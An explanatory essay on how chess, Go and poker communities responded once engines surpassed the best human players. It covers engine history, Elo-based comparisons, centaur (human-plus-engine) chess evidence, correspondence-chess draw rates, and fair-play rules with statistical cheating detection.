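# How human communities redesign activities after machines surpass them

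## When machines passed the best players of chess, Go and poker

Computer programs now play chess, Go and poker better than any human. Chess programs matched the world's best players in the late 1990s and surpassed them within a decade. Go programs did the same in 2016 and 2017, and poker programs between 2017 and 2019. People still play all three games for pleasure, titles and money, but players, federations and companies have had to rethink what help a player may use, how to detect forbidden help, which formats still make for a contest, how to train, and who will pay to watch. Mathematicians, doctors and programmers now work beside machines of comparable ability. Some of the solutions that worked in games may suit them, but others may depend on features that only games have.

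### What an engine does

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and scores positions. A chess engine builds a tree from the current position, made up of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming that each side always picks the branch that is best for itself, to find a recommended move and a single score for the current position. One point is worth roughly one pawn, and positive scores favour White. Broadcasters show this score on screen during play. Wilkenfeld's *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* gives +0.46 as an example of a small advantage for White and −2.00 as a decisive one for Black. Go engines usually give a probability of winning instead.

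An engine's score for a position depends on how far ahead it searches, because a refutation beyond that depth doesn't affect the score. The score also assumes best play from both sides. As a TechSpot article on elite chess points out, the engine doesn't account for how hard a move is for a person to find, so a position scored 0.00 can be much harder for one player than for the other.

### Chess: from Deep Blue to the last matches

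IBM built the computer Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion. It first played Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament pace. Kasparov went on to win the match 4–2. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the engineers then wrote a stronger evaluation function, improved the endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. The machine that played the rematch in New York in May 1997 evaluated 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

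The six games Kasparov played against Deep Blue in 1997 are weak evidence about who plays better chess, and the two sides disagreed about the conditions. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones, and the rules let the engineers modify the program between games. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened during the second game. IBM denied it, declined a rematch and retired the machine.

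For several years afterwards, the best humans could still draw matches against machines. Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002, after practising for months against a copy of it. Kasparov drew two matches in 2003, 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz. All three programs ran on computers that anyone could buy.

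Machines overtook the best chess players in 2005, when Hydra, a purpose-built machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½–½. That November in Bilbao, three former champions of FIDE, the international chess federation, lost 8–4 to Hydra, Junior and Fritz. The humans won only one of the twelve games. ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) reprints the account of that win, by Ruslan Ponomariov against Fritz, which was running on a laptop. Ponomariov was a pawn up when he pushed a pawn two squares to attack the queen. With his hand still on the piece, he realised he had forgotten that an enemy pawn could capture it under the *en passant* rule, and he wanted to resign. A few moves later Fritz played a bishop move that looked winning but lost, because the refutation lay deeper than the program could search. Ponomariov's win remains the last known human victory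 over a leading engine under normal tournament conditions.

World chess champion Vladimir Kramnik made the last major attempt to beat a computer when he played Deep Fritz in Bonn from 25 November to 5 December 2006. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) gives the result as 4–2 to the computer. Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, said "the science is done" and saw nothing more to learn from such matches.

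Strong chess engines soon stopped needing powerful hardware. In August 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. After that, any player or spectator could get grandmaster-strength advice from a phone.

### Go and poker

The method that had worked in chess did not work well in Go, because Go has hundreds of legal opening moves and nobody had written a good evaluation function for it. AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks instead. Its value network estimated the probability of winning from a given position, and its policy network proposed moves worth examining.

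DeepMind announced early in 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the professional Fan Hui. In March it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) called Lee the best player of the previous decade. Lee won the fourth game and retired in 2019. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo*, the program played leading professionals online in January 2017 under the name Master and won all 60 games. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Sixth Tone (2017) reported that Ke lost the first game by a very small margin. The margin is weaker evidence of a close game than it sounds, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of how much it won by.

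Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) announced the program's withdrawal from competition right after its match against Ke. Go players had fourteen months between Lee's defeat and Ke's, while chess players had nine years between Kasparov's and Kramnik's. Go players also had no long period of drawn matches in which to get used to being surpassed by machines.

Unlike chess and Go, poker has hidden cards and a random deal, so luck can decide a short match and a serious test takes thousands of hands. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It won about $1.77 million in play chips, or nearly 15 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). In 2019 Brown and Sandholm, working with Facebook, introduced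 Pluribus, which played at six-player tables. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck. The Pluribus sample is smaller and the margin less certain, but a six-player table is much closer to the game most people play for money.

The programs in these matches used different methods. A search program such as Deep Blue examines enormous numbers of possible continuations and scores them with rules that people wrote. A self-trained network such as AlphaGo Zero learns from games against itself which moves are worth examining and which side is likely to win, so it examines far fewer positions. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo, started with only the rules of the game. A poker program computes how often to bet, call or fold with each possible hand, so that its play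 is as hard as possible to exploit. Programs that do this for a chosen situation are called solvers, and poker players study their output much as chess players study the output of chess engines.

In chess the methods have since merged. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and self-play, played a hundred games against Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain. Wilkenfeld recounts that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72; in a later thousand games it won 155 and lost 6. The Stockfish developers added a neural network to their own search in 2020 and removed the last of their hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions that the developers had rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a self-trained open-source engine.

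### How large the gap is

Since no one stages even matches any more, the usual measure of the distance is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that closely approximates the federation's official tables:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

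D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game. Equal ratings give an E of 0.50. In the current table (FIDE, 2023), a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.92. After each game the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where K is 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. A grandmaster who draws with someone 200 points weaker therefore loses 2.6 points. E depends only on D, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

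Magnus Carlsen of Norway holds the record for the highest human rating, 2882, which he reached on the May 2014 list, according to FIDE's *Magnus Carlsen*. TechSpot puts modern Stockfish at 3653, or about 3650. For Carlsen at his peak, the rating difference D would be 2882 − 3650 = −768, and his expected score E would be 1/(1 + 10^(768/400)), or about 1.2%. In a hundred games, that would be about two draws and 98 losses. FIDE's table, which has only two decimals, gives the weaker side zero for any gap above 735 points.

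The 1% is an illustration rather than a measurement, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other engines. In *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a forum for engine programmers, De Billoëz (2026) noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated near 3800 on a list of fast games and near 3600 on a list of slower ones, and concluded that at least one figure had to be wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the lists are "two unconnected pools of players", so each ranks its own members accurately but its ratings have no fixed meaning in the other.

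*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one of a volunteer testing group's lists and 4093 on the group's list for Fischer random, which is chess with a shuffled back rank. With those ratings in the formula, Carlsen's expected score drops to 0.4% and 0.1%. Testers on an older Swedish list did try to keep engine ratings in line with human ones, by taking 100 points off every computer's rating in 2000. Kominek doubts that anyone will repeat that calibration with today's engines unless a sponsor puts up serious prize money.

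Even among humans, the prediction is poor at such large rating gaps. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who looked at 199 games from 2022 and 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. FIDE's table predicts a score of at least 98% for the favourites, but they scored 96.5%. Kominek guesses that strong humans sometimes settle for a quick draw, which an engine never does, so Carlsen could not count on the same leniency from Stockfish. The true figure for a human champion might be somewhat above 1% or well below it. The match results of 2005 and 2006, against much weaker engines than today's, leave little doubt that engines are ahead.

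### Who makes the decisions

Once machines surpass a game's best players, several groups with different interests shape what happens to it. Players decide how to prepare and whether to play. Federations such as FIDE and the Chinese Go Association write the rules and award the titles. Online platforms, such as Chess.com and the poker sites, set their own terms of use and keep a record of every move or bet. Organisers choose the format of an event and sponsors pay for it, though these roles can overlap. Sixth Tone lists the Chinese Go Association, a provincial sports bureau and Google as joint sponsors of the summit where Ke Jie lost. Spectators have no vote, but events depend on them for income. Many spectators want to see live engine analysis, although the same analysis would help a player cheat. The Norwegian programmer Steinar Gunderson, whose website showed Carlsen's games with live Stockfish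 analysis, told Wilkenfeld that chess on television would lack its drama without the computer.

The following sections cover the decisions that chess, Go and poker communities face, starting with whether to team up with the machine, which depends on whether a human still adds anything to its play. The next decision is where to ban the machine and how to enforce the ban. Players who obey the ban can still memorise an engine's analysis at home, so federations and organisers have to consider changing the game itself. They can also let humans play the machine with a handicap, meaning a head start for the weaker side. Poker needs separate treatment because solver advice is cheap and real money is at stake in every hand. The last questions are how to train with machines without losing the skill they are supposed to build, and how to earn a living from a game whose best player anyone can download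 for free. The professions come after that.

Chess players have used the word "freestyle" for two of these responses, which are unrelated. In the freestyle tournaments held from 2005 on, humans and engines competed as teams and could consult any program. More recently, promoters, with Carlsen as the best-known advocate, have given the name Freestyle Chess to Fischer random, or Chess960. Its back rank is shuffled, which makes memorised openings nearly useless, and players may not use engines during a game. Below, "freestyle" refers only to the team tournaments, and the shuffled game is called Fischer random, except in event names.

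## Testing whether a human still improves the machine's play: centaur chess

In chess, a centaur is a human and one or more engines choosing moves together. The idea became attractive in the late 1990s, when engines and grandmasters were about equally strong but made different mistakes, so each might catch the other's. To find out whether the human in such a team does any good, one has to compare the team with the right thing. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, write P(H) for the performance of the human alone, P(A) for the machine alone and P(H+A) for the two together. They then define two gains:

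augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose that in a hundred games against the same opponents, a grandmaster alone would score 20 points, an engine alone would score 60, and the two together score 55. Augmentation is 55 − 20 = +35, so the engine made the grandmaster much stronger. Synergy is 55 − 60 = −5, so the engine would have done better without him, perhaps because he overruled it in a few positions where it was right. If the team had scored 65, synergy would have been +5, and the grandmaster would have improved on the engine's result.

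A player deciding whether to buy an engine needs to know only how much better they play with it than without it. Deciding whether to overrule the engine requires comparing the human-engine team with the engine playing alone. Outside games, a meta-analysis of human-AI teams (discussed with the professions below) found that, on average, the teams outperformed humans alone (augmentation) but not the better of the human or the AI alone (synergy). Neither comparison measures what people learn from training with engines before a game.

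### Advanced Chess at León

Kasparov staged the first well-known trial in León, Spain, in June 1998 and called the format Advanced Chess. He played Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria, and each man had a PC with a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls that he hoped for the highest level of chess ever played, with the machines guarding against tactical blunders while the humans planned. He admits that the games were far from perfect, partly because the players had little time to consult their machines.

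A month before León, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. At León, playing with computers, they tied 3–3. The Independent reported that each won two games and drew two, and that Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. In *Chess*, a column in the same newspaper, Polhill (1998) called the match "an utterly futile exercise" and liked only the play-off, which was too fast for the laptops.

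Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to prove that, but the explanation is plausible. When two players use similar engines, much of each team's strength comes from the engine, so the difference between the humans matters less. The León match could not show whether either man had any synergy with his machine, because no engine played there alone.

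The city held an Advanced Chess event every June until 2002, with Viswanathan Anand, Anatoly Karpov and Kramnik among the players, according to the list in Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010). The organisers then stopped using computers, and ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003) suggested that the experiment might be over.

### The freestyle tournaments

Centaur chess moved online in June 2005, when the chess server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any help they liked, including engines, databases, friends, or a grandmaster. Seven more followed, the last in April 2008. Unlike the León events, the freestyle tournaments let engines compete on their own.

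With four teams left in the first event, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) drew the tentative conclusion that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs had won. Steven Cramton had an American rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen one of 1398. According to *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, a post on the Red Hot Pawn forum, they ran Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger on three computers, and in the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner rated above 2600. The Elo formula gives Cramton about half a point from a hundred unaided games against a 2600 player. (American and international ratings are not quite the same scale, but at this distance it hardly matters.)

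According to the same post, two entries using Hydra, which crushed Michael Adams later that month, were eliminated early, as was every other team that ran engines without strong human help. Kasparov adds that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. His conclusion, which people have repeated ever since, was that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

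The 2005 event supports the first half of that conclusion, the claim of synergy, because engines that played alone lost. That evidence comes from a single tournament with a small number of games. The second half has even less support, because it depends on one tournament win by a pair of amateurs, and nobody knows how often they would have won again.

### How a good centaur worked

Kasparov credits Cramton and Stephen with skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. An engine of 2005 needed coaching because its score for a position depended on how far ahead it searched. A team could work around the limit on search depth.

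The team gave the same position to several engines on separate computers. If they all ranked the same move first by a clear margin, the team played it and saved time on the clock. If their top moves differed, at least one engine had probably evaluated the position wrongly, so the team spent its time there. It played the first candidate move on an analysis board, added the most likely reply and perhaps a few more moves, and set the engines to search again from the new position. If the team had stepped six half-moves into a line, an engine that could search 18 half-moves ahead from the game position could now reach 24 half-moves along that line. The team then did the same for the other candidates, carried the new scores back to the starting position and compared them.

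The engine could not do this for every line because there were far too many, so somebody had to pick the lines that deserved the extra depth. The human didn't need to play better than the engine to choose them, but it helped to know the engines' habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites centaur players' reports that knowing where the machine was stronger and where it was weaker was important to success.

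Jon Edwards, an American who later became correspondence world champion, describes a misjudgement of this kind in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The engines of the time recommended castling because the resulting endgame left White a pawn ahead, but the extra pawn was worthless, since Black could block the dark squares for good. Edwards instead offered an exchange with a rook move, which led to an endgame that he could win but whose outcome lay well beyond the engines' search. In another game, from 2017, he played a bishop move that at low depth seems to lose a piece, but a bishop sacrifice four moves later refutes the apparent refutation. He describes that move as human-inspired and computer-confirmed, which fairly describes how centaurs divided the work.

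### What the tournaments could not measure

To measure synergy between humans and engines, a freestyle tournament needs an engine that enters alone, on the same hardware as the teams. The PAL/CSS series came closest to this in 2007, when the engine Rybka played by itself on 32 processors under the name Mission Control. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reported that it came first in the qualifier for the sixth event. In the final it came sixth. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that the winners were Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on the French Defence.

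Several centaurs finished ahead of an engine on powerful hardware, which can be read as synergy. But Vasik Rajlich also wrote Rybka. His team's edge could have come from human judgement during the games, from the couple's opening knowledge, or from knowing the program better than anyone else, and the final standings don't show which. With only ten finalists, each also played too few games for the difference between first and sixth to be strong evidence.

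Some teams had one ordinary computer and others had a cluster, so a centaur may have beaten an engine only because it had more computing power, or lost despite a real human contribution because it had less. In principle, a test could correct for this by giving the engine alone everything the team has, including the time the human spends thinking.

A third problem is that the teams were self-selected. This affects the best-known study of centaur results, *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), which looked at conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Ciancarini and Pareschi summarize it as finding that traditional chess ability predicts results less well once strong engines help choose the moves, and that skill at selecting, configuring and tuning engines begins to matter. Shoresh and Loewenstein report the finding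 more strongly, as no correspondence between players' results in human tournaments and their results as centaurs. They also describe the study's explanation, that technical skills took over, as speculation. The two summaries would lead to different advice for a player deciding whether to study chess or computers.

A weak chess player who is also bad at running engines has little reason to enter a freestyle tournament and little chance of qualifying. The weak players who do enter are therefore unusually good with engines, as Cramton and Stephen were, while a grandmaster can qualify on chess ability alone. Among these entrants, chess ability could look useless even if it helped every team that had it. Assigning players to engines at random would avoid the problem, but no sponsor of the freestyle series had a reason to pay for that.

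The series stopped in 2008. Chess for All Ages found traces of one or more events that the organisers held or tried to hold around the end of that year, but no full results, and by 2010 one of the websites was gone. The public evidence on centaurs at ordinary playing speeds therefore covers only engines far weaker than today's.

### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

The later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. They once sent their moves by post and now enter them on a server. In one event that began in June 2024, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) gave each player 50 days to start with and five more for each of the first 50 moves. ICCF rules allow engines, so every serious player is a centaur with time to use the best process they can devise. If humans still add something to an engine's play, one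 would expect to see it here.

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of every world championship final from the first to the 32nd. The table below shows a selection of these and adds the two latest finals from the federation's own reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025; Tani, 2026).

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
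|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126, plus 10 forfeits | 126 | 100% |
| 34th | December 2024 to August 2026, unfinished | about 57 of 105 | about 57 | 100% |

Draws were already becoming more common before engines were useful, so not all of the rise is due to computers. The dip in draws in the 32nd final is mostly due to one man, who finished last and lost 13 of his 16 games. At most 4 of the 120 games that didn't involve him had a winner. Edwards won that final with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He notes that Hans Berliner won the fifth final, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses.

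The 33rd final, which players often cite as proof that humans no longer matter, ended with 126 draws and ten wins, according to the federation. A player in *ELO rating*, a thread on the forum of the chess site Lichess, gives the same number of draws but says there were no decisive games. The ten wins were awarded after Aleksandr Dronov of Russia, a three-time champion, died in December 2023, a year into the event. They went to the ten opponents who had not yet finished their games with him. Tani calls the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". Those ten players drew all their other games and share the title with 8½ points out of 16. The other six finished on 8 because they had already drawn with Dronov.

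Earlier finals had a clear spread of scores. ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* shows that the last-placed player in the 24th scored 4 points out of 16, with three of his losses by default. The last-placed player in the 29th scored 6½, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

With 126 draws in a row, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.4% of games at this level are decisive. If a fraction p of games has a winner, the chance of seeing none in 126 games is (1 − p)^126, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0235. The 34th final, which began with only 15 players, was 54% finished on 23 August 2026, and Tani reports that all those games had "unfortunately" ended in draws. Adding these 57 or so games lowers the limit to about 1.6%.

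The limits are slightly too tight because the calculation treats the games as independent, although the same few people play all of them. Quiet games also finish sooner than lively ones, so a half-finished tournament contains too many draws. The ten games that Dronov left unfinished had each lasted over a year, and one or two of them might have had a winner.

### What a ceiling of draws conceals

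The draws can't show whether the human contributes anything. Chess is almost certainly a draw with best play, so two players who make no serious mistakes each score half a point, regardless of how they found their moves. P(A) and P(H+A) are then both ½, and the measured synergy is zero no matter how much the human contributes.

Suppose an engine playing alone would lose one correspondence game in 200, and a careful human partner would reduce that to one in 400. Over the 16 games each player plays in a world final, the human would prevent an average of 0.04 losses. By the usual standards of statistical testing, detecting this difference reliably would require more than nine thousand games by the engine alone and as many by the team, but an entire final has only 136 games.

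The ceiling also hides differences in equipment. Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, attributed the first 55 draws to "17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing" and believed that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, had a machine running 256 threads. Turgut shared the title with nine others.

Engine developers ran into the problem of too many draws before correspondence players did, and they addressed it by changing the starting position. Their main competition, TCEC, starts games from openings in which one side is about a pawn ahead, so that a win and a draw are roughly equally likely. Each pair of engines plays an opening twice, once from each side. An engine shows that it is stronger by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one. According to a thread by Uski, *ICCF tries to value draws*, the correspondence federation has tried openings of this type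 in an event for players rated around 2500.

Another experiment keeps the rules of play but changes how draws are scored. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, estimates that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn, and he announced a 13-player event to test a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw with equal material scores 2–2, and a draw with unequal material scores 3–1 in favor of the side with more. One reader objected that material is a poor guide to who stands better, and that nobody would dare to sacrifice a piece under such rules. Another asked why the federation doesn't ban computers, then acknowledged that it could enforce a ban only with statistics.

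The federation could not find 17 qualified people willing to play in the elite event's 34th final, and it has postponed the 35th to 2027. But entries to the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

The Lichess thread reports 136 draws and one win in the 2024 Candidates' tournament, the stage before the final, and says the loser had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. In a qualifying game discussed there, a player recaptured with the wrong piece and lost the equivalent of six pawns, a blunder that even the weak version of Stockfish in a web browser detects immediately. One participant took the loss as evidence that a human and an engine could still go wrong together, and that engines therefore had room to improve. Another replied that the human had interfered with the engine. The second explanation fits better, although only the loser knows whether he mistrusted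 the engine or mistyped the move.

### Simulated centaurs

Since nobody runs freestyle tournaments any longer, Shoresh and Loewenstein built teams out of software. Maia, a network trained only on human games, stood in for the human player at a level of about 1900 Elo. Its partner was a version of Leela that had learned only from playing itself. Neither program searched ahead. When both recommended the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The teams played a thousand games from 500 openings against Stockfish at a weak setting.

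In the first experiment, the partners were nearly equal. Alone, Maia scored 0.40 per game and Leela scored 0.35. A manager who tossed a coin scored between the two. The other managers all outscored the better partner, by the margins in the right-hand column.

| Manager | Team's score per game | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching one half-move ahead | 0.478 | +0.078 |
| Stockfish, best result of several deeper searches | 0.501 | +0.102 |
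| Network trained on the results of the team's games | 0.544 | +0.144 |
| Oracle that simulates both partners and the opponent | 0.799 | +0.400 |

The oracle would be illegal in a real game because it uses the opponent's future replies, but it shows roughly how much a perfect choice between the two partners could gain. More surprisingly, Stockfish was a worse manager than the trained network, which was given neither the rules nor the two recommended moves. At its deepest setting, the managing Stockfish would have scored 0.94 if it had played its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that its strength is a handicap in this role, because it picks the move that would be best if an expert played the rest of the game, but a weaker player has to continue from there.

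This gives some support to what Kasparov wrote about process, since knowing one's partners was worth more than extra chess skill. But the trained network had also learned some chess. When the researchers examined it, they found that it gave more weight to pieces under attack than to others. They infer that a centaur player who knew no chess would probably fail.

They then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions, raised the strength of the opponents, and left Maia unchanged. At the first step up, both Stockfish and the trained network still produced synergy, with Stockfish now producing more. At the next two steps neither did, although the oracle still produced plenty. The weaker partner had better moves in only a small number of positions, and no manager without the oracle's knowledge could identify those positions. No simple rule identified them either. A 1982 experiment had found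 machines better at tactics and humans better at positional play, especially with pawn structures. In the new teams, no single feature of this kind was much help in deciding which partner to trust.

Maia is only a stand-in for a human player. It matches human moves a little over half the time, and unlike a real centaur, it can't study a position for three days, argue with its partner or run a second engine. The simulation therefore probably understates what a good team could achieve, but it shows how synergy can disappear from results while the potential for it remains.

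### Partnership or liability

Kasparov's account of the 2005 tournament influenced writers outside chess. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen took up the idea and used human-machine chess teams as a model for the future of work. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought this irresponsible. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a comment in which he argued that engines were always going to keep improving, so the human would soon become a net liability. He estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and would have been shorter if computer chess had attracted more serious research after Deep Blue. In Go, he put it at a year at most, between Lee Sedol's match and Ke Jie's.

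One reader replied that nobody should generalise from games with fixed options and full information to all human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had done exactly that when it suited them. His criticism is fair, but it does not answer the objection, which applies to pessimists as well.

Gwern was right about the direction of change in chess, but his date is probably too early. The decade he allows ends at about the same time as the freestyle series, when teams were still finishing ahead of a 32-processor machine. In correspondence chess, Edwards was beating engine-assisted opponents with his own discoveries as late as 2017, and he attributes the end of that period to the neural-network engines that followed. He is an interested party, but the games are public. For Go, Gwern reasoned from AlphaGo's strength and cited no team results.

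The better the engine, the harder it is for a human to improve its play. Suppose the engine picks a wrong move in a share e of positions, and the human corrects a share c of those errors but spoils a share f of the good moves. If all mistakes are equally bad, he helps only when e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f. If the engine errs once in a hundred moves and he catches half of its errors, he can spoil about one good move in 200 and still break even. If it errs once in ten thousand moves, he can spoil only about one in 20,000, and a person who enters moves by hand may make that many typing errors. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such a human an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances left to improve a decision and many to damage it.

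They see a moving boundary between the tasks in which a human still adds to the machine and those in which the machine does at least as well alone. In 1998 the human's side included strategy and the choice of candidate moves. Later it shrank to deciding which lines deserved a deeper search, and they argue that people now contribute mainly by selecting, configuring and tuning engines. For this last step they rely on Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, whose evidence is hard to interpret because the teams were self-selected. Their own survey found only a handful of recent chess studies that measure synergy.

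The same formula can be used to test the effect of choosing and tuning engines. The machine alone would be an unattended standard copy of Stockfish, and the team would be a correspondence finalist with his selected engines, large computer and private opening files. A participant in the Lichess thread proposed half of this experiment, which was to join the federation, run Stockfish for three minutes on each move, play whatever it recommends, and see whether every game ends in a draw. He expected that it would, and said he knew nobody who could be bothered to try. The games would have to start from unbalanced openings to reveal any small advantage the finalists still have.

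## Banning machine help during play and detecting those who use it

Correspondence chess permits engines largely because nobody could stop players from using them at home during games that can last a year or more. At a tournament in a hall, a federation has to control the players for only a few hours. Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) have all settled on letting players prepare for such events with any engine but not consult one during the game.

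FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating as the deliberate use, during a game, of an electronic device or any other source of information or advice. Books, notes, coaches and spectators all count as sources. A printout of engine analysis is therefore legal at breakfast and illegal at the board, but a player who has memorised the printout may use all of it. An unsuccessful attempt counts as cheating too. (The definition also covers match-fixing and rating fraud, which have nothing to do with engines.)

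### Keeping the engine out of the room

A cheat needs either a device or an accomplice who has one. Federations rely on bans and searches to keep devices out. FIDE's regulations prohibit players from bringing phones into the playing hall, along with smart glasses, watches, pens and even wallets. Refusing a search or a scan is also a violation. The ban is much easier to enforce because the arbiter doesn't have to prove that anyone looked at the phone. However, it also penalises the occasional player who brings in a banned item by accident.

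An accomplice outside the hall needs to know the position and get a signal back to the player. Organisers can make it harder to follow the position by delaying the broadcast of the moves. In September 2022 the organisers of a top tournament in St. Louis introduced a 15-minute delay after Carlsen withdrew, an episode described below. Most moves take less than 15 minutes, so by the time the accomplice sees a position, the player has usually already moved. The delay does not stop somebody in the hall from passing on the moves, or a player from entering the position into a phone in the toilet. It also prevents spectators from following the game live.

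Online, the player sits at home with a computer that could run an engine in another window. Supervised events therefore require a camera, a shared screen and sometimes a microphone. FIDE treats a lost connection or a switched-off camera as a technical violation, which the arbiter can penalise, but not in itself as a sign of cheating. That seems right, since home internet connections fail for honest players as well. Fischer random gives no protection against live cheating either at home or in a hall, because an engine plays well from any starting position. (Poker players call such help real-time assistance.)

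Professional shogi tightened its rules later than chess. In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association announced that, from December, players would have to leave phones and other electronic devices in lockers and stay in the building until their game ended. Shogi's longest title games run over two days, so a player with a phone could also check the unfinished position overnight.

Go has no counterpart to FIDE that governs professional play worldwide. The professional associations of China, Japan and South Korea each set their own device rules and penalties, so the penalty for the same offence can depend on where it happened.

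### Predicting a fair player's moves

Searches catch only players who are carrying something, but statistical analysis of the moves alone can also point to cheating after the event. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the only method FIDE currently approves for this purpose.

*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) starts by estimating how people of each rating choose moves. Regan trained the model on all the available in-person games played at normal tournament pace from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating, at steps of 25 points from 1025 to 2825. Strong engines supply a value for every legal move, and the model uses no other chess knowledge. Three numbers describe a player: one for strategic judgement, one for surviving tactical complications, and one that falls as the player thinks more deeply.

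From these numbers the model computes a probability for each legal move. The probability of an inferior move is a power of the probability of the best one:

pᵢ = p₁^aᵢ

The exponent aᵢ is 1 for the best move and grows with the value that move i loses. Suppose a position has four legal moves with exponents 1, 2, 3 and 3. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. For a weaker player the exponents are closer together, say 1, 1.5, 2 and 2, and the best move's probability drops to about 0.41. Regan compares this to rolling a thousand-sided die with the moves painted on its faces.

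It is hard to predict whether a player will match the engine's first choice on a single move, but the total number of matches over many moves is predictable. If a player has a 50% chance of matching in each of 100 positions, the expected number of matches is 50 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A player who matches 65 times is three standard deviations above expectation, which is a z-score of 3. Positions from one game are not quite independent, so Regan lowers his z-scores by 10–15%, which would reduce the 3 to between 2.55 and 2.7.

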